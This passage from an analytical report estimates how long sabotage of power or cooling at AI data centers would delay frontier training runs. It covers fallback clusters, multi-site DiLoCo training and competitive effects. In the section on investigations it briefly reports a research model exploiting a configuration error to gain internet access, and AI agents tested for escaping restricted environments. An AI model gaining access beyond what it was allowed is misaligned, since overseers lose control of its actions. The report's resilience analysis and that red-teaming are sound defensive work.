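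Restoring part of the power is often worthwhile. Suppose a run has 45 days left when the power fails. Temporary equipment can restore 60 percent of the power after 21 days, while full repair would take 180 days. Waiting for the full repair delays the run by 180 days. If the developer resumes on 60 percent of its accelerators after 21 days, the remaining work takes 75 days instead of 45, so the total delay is 21 + 30 = 51 days.

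A site with only part of its power restored could probably get a little more computing by running more chips at reduced power than by running fewer at full power, because chips use electricity less efficiently at their top speed. The gain would depend on how much of the site's supply goes to cooling and networks, which need power however fast the chips run.

As the example shows, the longest waits in the table matter less than they seem to. A developer with 45 days of training left will not wait six months for a new transformer, let alone three years. It will use temporary equipment, move the run or end it early. The long wait matters for the site's later work, and for a developer with no other site.

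### Gladstone AI's estimate

The best-known warning about months-long outages comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American AI security consultancy. After interviewing security and data center specialists, they argue that some fairly cheap attacks could disable a major AI data center for six months to a year. They base this partly on how long replacement equipment takes to arrive. They add that much of it comes from China, which could slow deliveries during a confrontation.

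Long waits for equipment make that range possible. Several kinds of large equipment took more than six months to arrive in 2025, and parts of AWS's UAE region were still out of service after six and a half months. A site with little reserve capacity, no suitable spare and no access to temporary equipment could plausibly stay offline for that long.

However, six months to a year is probably too high as a general estimate. The published version leaves out the details of the attacks, for understandable reasons, so outsiders cannot check which equipment it assumes an attack would damage or how much reserve the site would have. It seems to treat the wait for a new part as the length of the outage, which is right only if the operator cannot repair the damaged part, borrow or rent another, or work around the loss. A leading developer would have strong reasons to try all of these, and plenty of money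 to do so.

The four documented cases, only two of them attacks, are too few to support a probability estimate. AWS's outage fits the range, but it followed military strikes, probably repeated ones, in an active war. Abilene recovered in days from a failure much closer to a narrow attack on cooling, but bad weather caused that failure, and a saboteur would try to do as much damage as possible. At most, the cases justify treating an outage of six months or more as a severe case and one of several days to several weeks as the more likely result of serious damage to power or cooling alone.

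China's role is the hardest factor to judge. Delayed exports would lengthen the wait for any part that only Chinese factories could supply quickly, and would slow the construction of new sites. But an operator repairing one damaged site needs only a limited amount of equipment, which it might find at another American project. The risk would grow if several sites needed the same parts at once.

Gladstone's estimate is also for the facility rather than the training run. A building can be out of action for a year while the run it housed finishes elsewhere only a few weeks late. An attack would therefore not necessarily set back the developer's work by six months, even if the range is correct.

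### Has sabotage ever stopped a frontier run?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known sabotage of power or cooling appears to have halted a frontier training run. The strikes on Yandex stopped machines that train language models, but those machines were small by frontier standards, and Yandex has not said whether a large run was in progress. Reports on the AWS strikes describe harm to banks and other cloud customers but do not mention frontier training.

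The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because clusters of this size have existed for just a few years and developers seldom announce when a run stops or why. The Abilene outage became public as a detail in Bloomberg's reporting on a failed lease negotiation. An operator that suspected sabotage would have even less reason to publicize it, at least until investigators had ruled out an ordinary fault.

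## Continuing the run on other hardware

A developer rarely has to wait for a damaged site to reopen. If part of the cluster still has power and cooling, training can resume there at reduced speed, often within minutes or hours. If none of it does, the developer can load the latest checkpoint at another site. That would probably take up to three days if the hardware matches and several weeks if it does not. The other site needs a large enough cluster, and the work already running there has to stop.

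### Running on the surviving part

If one of the four buildings in a cluster like Meta's loses power for 30 days, 3 of the 12 replicas shut down. The run can continue on the other nine at three-quarters of its normal speed, so it loses 7.5 days instead of 30. This works only if the network and storage that those nine share still have power.

A run without independent replicas can shrink too, but it has to restart from its persistent checkpoint, with the model divided among fewer accelerators. If the training software can already do this and the surviving servers stayed on, the restart should take an hour or so. If engineers have to write and test code for the new arrangement, it could take days.

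Losing replicas also changes the training itself, because each one handled part of the batch, the data that the run processes in one step. The developer could give each of the nine remaining replicas a third more data, which keeps the batch the same size but makes each step take a third longer. The training then follows the original plan almost exactly. Meta's system instead keeps steps at their normal length and uses a batch that is a quarter smaller. Either way, the run processes the same amount of data per day.

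A smaller batch makes each update noisier, because the update averages over fewer examples. Developers can compensate by reducing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Salpekar and colleagues tried scaling it with the number of healthy replicas and with the square root of that number. With 9 of 12 replicas left, those rules give 75 and 87 percent of the normal rate. The square-root rule generally worked better.

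To check model quality, the team trained models that use three billion parameters for each token (a word or word fragment) on 500 billion tokens. When replicas dropped out, progress fluctuated for a while, more so with three missing than with one. But the final models were about as good as those from an undisturbed run on the same amount of data, at predicting text and on separate tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics.

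These models were far smaller than a frontier model, but developers also often choose to start a run with small batches and enlarge them later, which is another reason to expect little harm. The main effect of a reduced cluster is probably that the run takes longer.

A long absence does create one practical problem, which is leftover training data. In Meta's system, a failed replica later resumes at the point in its own data where it stopped, so the run doesn't skip or repeat any of it. After 30 days away, the replica would still have a month of data left when the others finished. The developer would have to share that data among the other replicas, which Meta's engineers consider possible but have not needed to do.

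### Loading the checkpoint elsewhere

Copying the checkpoint takes under an hour over a fast link, and is unnecessary if the second site already has a copy. The training data is larger. Twenty trillion tokens of text fill roughly 80 terabytes, which would take just under two hours to copy at 100 gigabits per second, while a collection of images and video could reach 5 petabytes and take more than four days. Training can start as soon as the first portion of the data arrives.

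To continue the run at a second site, operators first save and stop whatever is running there. Engineers then fit the model to the new cluster, resume training, and watch the first few hundred steps to check that the model is learning as it was before the interruption.

Fitting the model to different hardware can be slow. According to *Agora* (2026), centralized training assumes a fast network with a known layout, identical accelerators and a stable pool of machines. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, while links between servers carry tens, so engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. A run tuned for racks of 72 closely linked GPUs would perform badly on servers of eight until engineers divided the model differently among the GPUs. NVIDIA offers software that chooses how to divide the model based on link speeds, which should shorten this work, but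 the team would still have to test the result.

Moving to another maker's chips is harder still. Low-level code written for Nvidia's GPUs does not run on Google's TPUs, and small differences in arithmetic could disturb a run in progress. A developer that regularly trains on both has already solved most of these problems.

No developer appears to have published the timing of such a move for a frontier run, so the times below are estimates.

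| Second cluster | Main work before training resumes | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips and network, with checkpoint and data in place and a rehearsed plan | Clear the cluster and restart | Under a day |
| Same chips and network, without preparation | Copy files, clear the cluster, test | 1 to 3 days |
| Another generation of chip from the same maker | Divide the model differently, tune, test | 1 to 3 weeks |
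| Another maker's chips, with no existing code for them | Rewrite code, tune, test | 1 to 3 months |

Renting a replacement cluster at short notice is not realistic. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies in 2025 often let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks to months, which is at most a few percent of a frontier cluster. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year, and building a data center for hundreds of thousands took one to two years. The replacement therefore has to be a cluster that the developer or a close partner already runs.

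### What the move displaces

A leading developer is unlikely to have 100,000 accelerators sitting idle, so the move will interrupt something else.

Experiments are probably the easiest work to stop. They and other development work take up most of a developer's research computing, and pausing them costs no revenue. The harm comes later, when the next model is delayed or turns out weaker. But experiments tend to be small, so the machines that run them may be scattered across several sites without the fast network that one large job needs.

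Taking machines from inference slows answers for customers right away, and some customers have contracts that guarantee service. Inference clusters may also have weaker networks than a training job needs. They are better suited to a run in its reinforcement learning stage, since most of that work is generating text. The machines that update the model's weights would still need a well-connected cluster, but a smaller one.

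The developer could also interrupt another large training run and use its hardware. That makes sense if the damaged run is more urgent, but it mostly moves the delay from one model to another.

### Training at several sites at once

A developer can avoid an emergency move by spreading the run over several sites from the start. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several laboratories already train across data centers, largely because it is hard to find enough power in one place. According to the technical notes *multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple sites and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Gemini's training was synchronous between sites, so the additional sites gave Google more chips but did not necessarily protect the run from an outage.

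In ordinary synchronous training, the sites have to exchange gradients at every step, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. For a model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set is 4 terabytes. If each step takes 20 seconds, the exchange requires about 1,600 gigabits per second in each direction.

Google's DiLoCo method (short for Distributed Low-Communication) reduces this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps. The sites then share only how far their weights have moved since the last exchange:

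**Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)**

Here θ is the weights that all the sites started from, θᵢ is the weights that site *i* has reached, and k is the number of sites. A second optimizer treats the average change, Δ, as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All the sites then continue from the new θ. If they exchange every 24 steps instead of every step, traffic falls 24-fold.

The original method still makes the sites wait for one another at each exchange, so one slow or failed site can hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tries to fix this weakness, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, removes the wait. Its method divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one per step in the background. A central program, the synchronizer, merges whatever has arrived and can continue even if only one group of chips has sent its fragment. A group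 that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a healthy group.

For the two-trillion-parameter model, sending a 24th of the weights each step would take about 67 gigabits per second, which a single fast commercial link can carry. This assumes that the method works at that size, but the largest tests have used far smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data center. Ordinary synchronous training over the same links was more than ten times slower, but the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a serious effort would reserve more bandwidth. The paper also cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that independent participants trained over the internet.

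Google tested large-scale failures only in simulation, using thousands of real chips at most. With 1.2 million simulated chips in eight groups, the cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a synchronous system that could also shrink and grow. The model's test scores were almost the same. The simulated failures were scattered chip faults. Google did not report a test of losing a whole region for weeks, which should be simpler in one respect because the group leaves only once.

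The same method could help after a stop by letting a developer add whatever hardware it can borrow. In one test, Google quadrupled the number of chip groups for half of the training work, and the run took 38 percent less time, almost exactly the largest saving possible with the extra chips. In another, it combined two generations of TPU whose speeds differed by 18 percent. The faster chips did not have to wait for the slower ones, and the model was about as good as one from a run in which they did. Both tests used models with only two billion parameters.

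Exchanging weights too rarely may harm the model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers that exchanged weights every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6 percent overhead, and sites left the run four times without data being lost or repeated. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. The long interval may explain part of the gap, since Google found almost no loss in quality when weights were exchanged every 24 steps.

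Spreading a run over four equal sites limits the damage from losing one of them, provided the other three can keep training. A 30-day outage at one site would then set the run back 7.5 days. The same is true of four buildings on one campus, but separate sites are much less likely to fail together. If each site is as likely to fail as the original one, outages will be about four times as frequent but each will cause a quarter of the delay, so the expected loss over many runs stays the same. That is still a clear improvement for a developer worried about one disastrous delay. In a fully synchronous run, spreading out makes things worse, because an outage at any of the four sites stops them all.

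Using several sites helps less if they share a power grid, and *multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper that describes jobs spanning several data centers on the same grid. More sites also mean more copies of the weights to protect from theft. The developer would also need a current copy of the synchronizer's state at a second site, or losing the synchronizer's building could interrupt training at every site.

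The largest companies seem able to afford to spread a training run across distant sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI judges a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, to be technically feasible. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Volunteers' computers are not a realistic fallback. In *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that volunteer projects will gather enough computing power for frontier training this decade.

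### How much computing is at one site

OpenAI's campus in Abilene illustrates how concentrated frontier computing has become. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus's eight buildings hold the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, and supply 824 megawatts to the computing equipment. The last two buildings probably opened around November 1, 2026. Epoch AI infers much of this from satellite images and company statements.

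Each building holds roughly 50,000 current GPUs, so a run on 100,000 would fill two buildings, or a quarter of the campus. If one building failed, the developer could move that half of the run elsewhere on the campus, if the network allowed it. Three days without one building's GPUs would waste about 3.6 million accelerator-hours, fewer than the building's power draw alone would suggest.

Abilene's share of OpenAI's total computing is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $45 billion by late 2026, and Abilene, which cost $31 billion, would account for about 70 percent.

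This is probably too high, because OpenAI has grown faster than that. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 in 2024. Abilene had 206 megawatts at the end of 2025 and has added 618 since. It now has about a third of OpenAI's power if the company added nothing elsewhere in 2026, or about a seventh if total capacity tripled again. Abilene's chips are newer than average, so its share of OpenAI's computing is somewhat higher than its share of the power. A fifth to a half of the computing seems a reasonable guess.

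On that guess, OpenAI's other sites together have one to four times as much computing as Abilene. A 100,000-GPU run would need between 6 and 25 percent of it, which OpenAI could spare. Finding 100,000 suitable chips on one fast network would be harder. A second site with half that number could still help a great deal. If the first site were down for 30 days and the move took three, the second would complete 13.5 days' worth of training at the original speed before the first reopened.

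A run that used all of Abilene would be much harder to replace, because it would take between a quarter and all of the computing at the other sites. As runs grow to fill whole campuses, developers will find it harder to keep a full-size alternative, so running at reduced speed and training across multiple sites will become more important.

### Isolated and classified clusters

Some training runs could move to very few other clusters because they are isolated for security. A government might train a classified model on machines with no connection to outside networks, and a company might isolate its most sensitive run to prevent theft.

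A courier could carry the checkpoint to another city in a day, since a 28-terabyte file fits on a single large solid-state drive. The main difficulty is that the second site has to meet the same security rules, with an approved building, vetted staff and inspected hardware. Bringing a commercial cluster up to that standard in an emergency would take weeks at best and more likely months, by which time engineers might well have repaired the original site. A government could seize commercial chips to speed things up, but the building and staff would still need approval.

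There are no good public figures on how many classified clusters could run a frontier-scale job. If a project has only one, the delay is roughly the length of the outage plus the time to restart. A ten-week repair would delay the model by about ten weeks, while a company with a matching second cluster might lose three days.

Independent replicas in separate buildings are therefore more useful to an isolated project than to a company with several campuses. The project could also split its chips between two approved sites from the start and link them with a dedicated encrypted line, or keep a second approved cluster running less urgent classified work. Both options mean paying for security twice and giving more people access to the model, which the isolation was meant to avoid.

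## Worked estimates of the total delay

A classified project with only one approved cluster may have to wait for repairs, while a company with several campuses can usually continue training elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 accelerators, expects the run to take 90 days, and loses power or cooling on day 45. The model could finish anywhere from less than a day to six months late, depending on the outage and the other hardware available.

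All the inputs below are illustrative and do not describe a particular site.

| Input | Value in the example | Discussed under |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last checkpoint (A) | 17 minutes, half of a 33-minute interval | Work lost since the last checkpoint |
| Restart time (R) | 10 hours | Restarting a stopped cluster |
| Spare pool | 2 percent, or 2,000 accelerators | Damaged accelerators and the stock of spares |
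| Outage (D) | 6 hours, 3 days, 90 days or 180 days | How long power and cooling take to restore |
| Second cluster | 60 percent of the original capacity, after 14 days | Continuing the run on other hardware |

The whole run takes 100,000 accelerators × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million accelerator-hours, and half of that work remains when the run stops. The 90 days already include the time lost to everyday failures.

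### Four cases

In the mildest case, power fails for six hours and nothing breaks. Lost work, outage and restart add up to:

**0.28 + 6 + 10 = 16.3 hours**

The run finishes about 16 hours late, a loss of 1.6 million accelerator-hours on 100,000 accelerators. The restart accounts for more of the delay than the power failure does. The restart could take 4 to 24 hours, so the total delay could be 10 to 30 hours. To keep the delay to half a day, engineers would have to restart the cluster in under six hours.

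Now suppose the cooling fails for three days. The winter outage at Abilene, which Tom's Hardware describes as lasting multiple days, may have been about that long. The heat ruins 1 percent of the accelerators, but the 2,000 spares easily cover the 1,000 broken ones, so there is no shortage afterwards:

**0.28 + 72 + 10 = 82.3 hours, or 3.4 days**

The stop wastes 8.2 million accelerator-hours. The slowest restart would bring the delay to 4.0 days.

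A more serious failure takes out half the cluster for 90 days, even after the developer has used its spares. The other half keeps its power, storage and network, so training continues at half speed. The remaining 45 days of work take 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 days, so the delay is 45 days. The missing chips would have supplied 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million accelerator-hours. Fitting the job onto the surviving half adds only about an hour. Because the run ends just as the missing half returns, a longer repair would not delay it further. A 30-day repair would cut the delay to 15 days.

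In the worst case, the developer loses the whole site for six months. If it waits, the model is 180 days late and the idle chips waste about 430 million accelerator-hours, twice what the entire run needed. But suppose a second cluster, with 60 percent of the original capacity, takes over after two weeks. That is a realistic interval if its chips are of a different generation. The delay is then:

**14 + 45/0.6 − 45 = 44 days**

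Training stops for 14 days and then takes another 75 days on the second cluster. The run would have needed 45 more days anyway, so the total delay is 44 days. Moving the run cuts the delay by three-quarters, but the chips at the first site sit idle for as long as they would have without the move. The run also uses 108 million accelerator-hours on the second cluster that would otherwise have gone to other work.

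| Case | Compute-time lost, in accelerator-hours | Share of the whole run | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage, no damage | 1.6 million | 0.8% | 0.7 days |
| Three-day outage, spares cover the damage | 8.2 million | 3.8% | 3.4 days |
| Half the capacity gone for 90 days | 108 million | 50% | 45 days |
| Site lost for six months, developer waits | About 430 million | 200% | 180 days |
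| Site lost for six months, second cluster takes over | About 430 million | 200% | 44 days |

### Which inputs matter

The next table starts from the three-day outage and its delay of 3.4 days, then changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last checkpoint | 0 to 2.2 hours | 3.4 to 3.5 days |
| Spare pool | 5% down to 0.4% | 3.4 to 3.7 days |
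| Restart time | 4 to 24 hours | 3.2 to 4.0 days |
| Damaged share of chips, with no replacements | 0 to 30% | 3.4 to 20.9 days |
| Outage | 1 to 30 days | 1.4 to 30.4 days |

The age of the checkpoint hardly affects the total delay. Its upper value, 2.2 hours, is a full save interval in the longest phase of the 504-GPU run in *From Detection to Recovery*, so it is pessimistic for a large developer. Restart time matters a little more, but a poor restart takes less than a day longer than a very good one.

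The lower value for the spare pool comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, which calculates that a million-GPU cluster could handle its everyday failures with 480 spare servers out of 125,000, assuming a one-day wait for each replacement. A developer that sized its spare pool this way would have far fewer spares than the 2 percent in the example, but if 1 percent of its chips were damaged, it would lose only about a quarter of a day more. No plausible spare pool would cover heavy damage.

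For the six-month loss of a site, the starting point is the 44-day delay with a second cluster.

| Input changed | Range | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last checkpoint | 0 to 2.2 hours | 44.0 to 44.2 days |
| Outage at the first site | 90 days to a year | 44 days throughout |
| Work left when the run stops | 10 to 80 days | 21 to 67 days |
| Time until the second cluster takes over | 3 to 60 days | 33 to 90 days |
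| Capacity of the second cluster | 100% down to 30% | 14 to 119 days |

Here an outage longer than about 89 days adds no further delay, because by then the run has finished on the second cluster. That cluster's capacity matters most, but even a small cluster shortens the delay. One with 20 percent of the original capacity could not finish the run before the first site reopened, but it could complete 33 days' worth of training in the meantime, reducing the delay from 180 days to about 147.

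A nine-month run, which Epoch AI considers about the longest that makes economic sense, would have 135 days of work left at its halfway point. The same second cluster would complete about 100 days of that work before the first site reopened. If the run then moved back to the first site, the delay would be roughly 80 days.

The developer has to decide whether to move before it knows how long the repair will take. AWS's first forecast for its Gulf sites proved too optimistic, and after six months it was giving customers no date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A developer that trusted an early forecast and waited 60 days before preparing the second cluster would finish 104 days late instead of 44. Preparing the move from the first day therefore makes sense, even if the repair might be quick. Preparation ties up some engineers but displaces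 little other work until the run moves.

### If no checkpoint survives

The age of the checkpoint is unimportant only if a usable copy survives. If the sabotage destroys every usable copy, the run starts over and repeats 45 days of training, or 108 million accelerator-hours.

| Case | Delay with a checkpoint | Delay without one |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage | 0.7 days | 45.7 days |
| Three-day outage | 3.4 days | 48.4 days |
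| Half the capacity gone for 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Site lost, developer waits | 180 days | 225 days |
| Site lost, second cluster takes over | 44 days | 119 days |

With the second cluster, losing the checkpoints adds 75 days instead of 45, because the repeated work also runs at 60 percent of normal speed.

Organizations lose data this way, usually because one system was left out of an otherwise sensible backup policy. In 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took down 96 systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. The other was an 858-terabyte drive where officials stored their work, and its contents were permanently lost.

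The Korean drive held as much data as about 30 checkpoints of a two-trillion-parameter model. A developer needs only one recent checkpoint at another site, so size is not a good reason to go without one. The bigger risk is probably that automatic copying stops without anyone noticing. A 1 percent chance of having no usable copy adds 0.45 days to the expected delay, almost 40 times the average loss from a 17-minute-old checkpoint.

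In an intermediate case, the developer sends a copy of the model to another site once a week, and the sabotage destroys everything newer. The average loss would be 3.5 days of training, which would roughly double the delay from the three-day outage.

### Repeated stops

A single stop of a few days matters little to a 90-day run, but a series of them would add up. Suppose a stop comes every T days and each costs D days. In this formula, D includes the lost work and the restart as well as the outage. The run then advances at a fraction of its normal speed:

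**Progress = (T − D)/T**

If each stop sets the run back 10 days and one comes every 30 days, the run makes progress on only two-thirds of days. Ninety days of work then takes 90 ÷ (2/3) = 135 days. The delay is about 45 days, though it could be 40 or 50 depending on when the first stop comes. If each stop set the run back by as many days as there are between the start of one stop and the next, the run would never finish.

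Restart time matters much more when stops are frequent. With a six-hour outage every week, each stop delays the run by 16.3 hours, and the run advances at 90 percent of its normal speed. Cutting the restart from 10 hours to 4 would raise that to 94 percent and remove more than a third of the delay.

The formula assumes every stop causes the same delay, but damage can accumulate. If each stop ruins 1 percent of the chips and no replacements arrive, the first two stops use up the spares and the third leaves the run short of chips. Rental companies may also run out of suitable chillers or generators.

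However, after one suspicious stop the developer would probably add guards and backup equipment, and it could divide the run among separate buildings. With independent replicas in four buildings, a 10-day stop in one of them costs only 2.5 days of progress. If such a stop happened every 30 days, the run would advance at 92 percent of its normal speed, compared with 67 percent for an undivided run. Each attempt would also face better defenses, leave more evidence for investigators, and give the victim's government more reason to retaliate.

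The war in the Gulf shows that attackers can strike repeatedly, but also that those affected can adapt. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain data center months after the first attack, Tom's Hardware reports, but most customers had already moved out, which left less work to interrupt. The UAE is now considering spreading out a planned AI complex and building parts of it underground, according to Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*. Iran was already at war and had no need to hide its involvement. A secret campaign against one developer would be much harder to keep up.

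### What the calculation leaves out

For short outages, the most important delay these estimates leave out is probably the investigation. A developer that suspected sabotage would want to find out what had happened before restarting, and the police or an intelligence agency might insist that it do so.

OpenAI's two recent pauses roughly show how long a review can take even when nothing is physically broken. OpenAI says it used the two-week pause in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its training environments, test them against simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found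 previously unknown flaws, which the company had to fix. Training resumed on October 1. An investigation of physical sabotage would involve different work, but it could also expand if investigators found other weaknesses.

Investigators can usually work while crews repair the site, so the longer of the two jobs determines how long the chips stay idle. If the investigation takes 14 days, the six-hour and three-day outages both cause a delay of about 14.4 days, which is more than 20 times the original estimate for the six-hour outage. An investigation of that length would not lengthen the delay from a six-month outage, unless investigators also stopped the second cluster to check it.

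Authorities carried out three forensic inspections at Daejeon between Saturday, when firefighters fully extinguished the blaze, and the following Monday. By that Monday afternoon, 73 of the 647 affected government services were working again, and officials expected recovery to take longer than the two weeks first mentioned, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. It is unclear how much the inspections slowed the work. Crews also had to remove dust from the equipment, a job they expected to take two weeks before they shortened the schedule, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

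Even when everything works again, a developer that has just suffered a visible attack may not trust its systems and might reasonably worry about a hidden attack as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which discusses how states might disrupt each other's AI projects, describes covert sabotage that weakens a model without stopping its training.

Testing could resolve some of that doubt. Salpekar and colleagues describe a test in which a server repeats the same short piece of training under settings that should give identical results every time. Any difference between the saved copies points to faulty hardware. Running the test on all the servers at once for 12 hours would extend the delay by the same amount and use 1.2 million accelerator-hours. But Meta designed the test to find chips that occasionally miscalculate, and a clean result would not rule out deliberate tampering.

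Hardware that the developer refuses to use has the same effect on the run as broken hardware. If the developer rejected a quarter of the cluster, the shortfall after spares would be 23 percent, and the remaining 45 days of work would take about 13 days longer. If the developer doubts the checkpoint, every day of training it discards adds a day to the delay.

The calculation also leaves out staff time and money. If 100 engineers and technicians spent a month on the recovery, that would take about eight person-years of work, much of it from specialists who would otherwise be preparing the next model. An executive at the data center operator Switch told Malik that the main cost of a breakdown is the idle computing, not the broken part. At the cloud prices Bhardwaj and colleagues used, just under $9 per GPU-hour, the three-day outage would waste about $72 million of computing. A developer that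 owns its chips or rents them on a long contract pays considerably less.

Other omissions make the estimates too high, such as the option of adding chips partway through a run, which Epoch AI believes developers can do with some engineering effort. About 8,300 extra accelerators for the last 45 days would make up the 3.4 days lost to the three-day outage, but no realistic number would make up for losing the site for six months.

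The release schedule may also have some slack. If a developer has two weeks to spare between the end of training and the planned release, the six-hour and three-day outages need not change the release date, and a 44-day delay in training becomes a 30-day delay for customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards, and that a White House official said the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release. The original timing was unclear, so outsiders could not tell how long the delay would be.

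## What a delay costs a developer in a race with rivals

If half a cluster is lost for 90 days and the run finishes 45 days late, the developer falls behind by at most about 1.8 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. The best models from the top two developers were about 2 points apart in September 2026, so that delay could erase nearly all of such a lead. A three-day outage would erase about a fifteenth of it. Both losses are probably smaller in practice, because the developer's other work continues while one run is delayed.

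### How far ahead the leaders are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason through a problem before answering. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives about 15. The midpoint gives a simple conversion:

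**Points lost = 14.5 × days of delay / 365**

Each day is worth about 0.04 points, and a 2-point lead is worth about 50 days.

In Epoch AI's table, twelve models took and then lost first place between September 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of 52 days. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4 was first for almost a year from March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. A 45-day delay would have used up about an eighth of GPT-4's time in first place, but it would use up most of a typical recent model's.

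Developers hold first place for longer than their models do, because they often beat their own records. OpenAI was first for all but 39 days of those 21 months. If GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, had come out 45 days late, it would have led for only two days before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it. But OpenAI would have stayed first until then, because its previous model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was still ahead of everyone else's. A delay hurts more when the developer is trying to catch up. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, released together in December 2025, had both been 45 days late, Google would have led for 68 days instead of 23.

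Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the frontier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, and the best closed model had passed that level in early March. The lag has varied, and DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month behind when it came out in January 2025.

The table applies the conversion to four of the delays estimated for a 90-day run.

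| Calendar delay | Points lost, at most | Share of a 2-point lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 days | 0.03 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 3.4 days | 0.14 | 7% | 3% |
| 45 days | 1.8 | 89% | 37% |
| 180 days | 7.2 | 358% | 148% |

Only the six-month delay is long enough for open-weight models to catch up, and only if the developer released nothing else in that time.

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a leading model is about 3 points either way, or eleven weeks of progress, so the index does not reliably show which of two close rivals is ahead. Another index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score in September. Both indexes cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a better one in-house.

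### Why the conversion is an upper bound

The conversion treats each day of delay as a day without any progress, which would be true only if sabotage stopped all the developer's work. Much of the progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers can keep improving while a run is down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score, and treats doubling the efficiency of its algorithms as equivalent. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year, which would add about 7 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 or 10. The total is somewhat above the 14 points a year that the index shows, so the estimates are rough, but algorithms seem to account for about two-fifths of the progress. If work on algorithms continued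 at full speed during a 45-day stop, the developer would lose about 1 point instead of 1.8. The delayed model might not get the full benefit of that work, since engineers cannot redesign it halfway through training, but the next one would.

The developer can also release the model on time with less training. If half the cluster is out for 90 days starting at the midpoint of a run, the model will have had three-quarters of its planned training by the original finish date. By the same estimate, the developer would lose about 1.9 points by stopping there, almost exactly as much as by finishing 45 days late. After the three-day outage, waiting is better, because the developer loses 0.14 points by waiting and 0.25 by cutting the run short. For runs longer than about five months, the last few days of training add so little that cutting them is usually better.

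New chips also soon supply more computing than was lost. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If a developer with 400,000 accelerators grows at that rate and loses 108 million accelerator-hours, as in the 45-day case, its added chips would make up the lost hours within about 80 days. The loss would be only 1.6 percent of its computing over the following year. Rivals are buying chips as well, so this growth does not by itself win back a lost position, but a fixed loss matters less each month.

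### When a delay costs more

A delay is most damaging when a rival is about to release something comparable. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and cut its price by 20 percent, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

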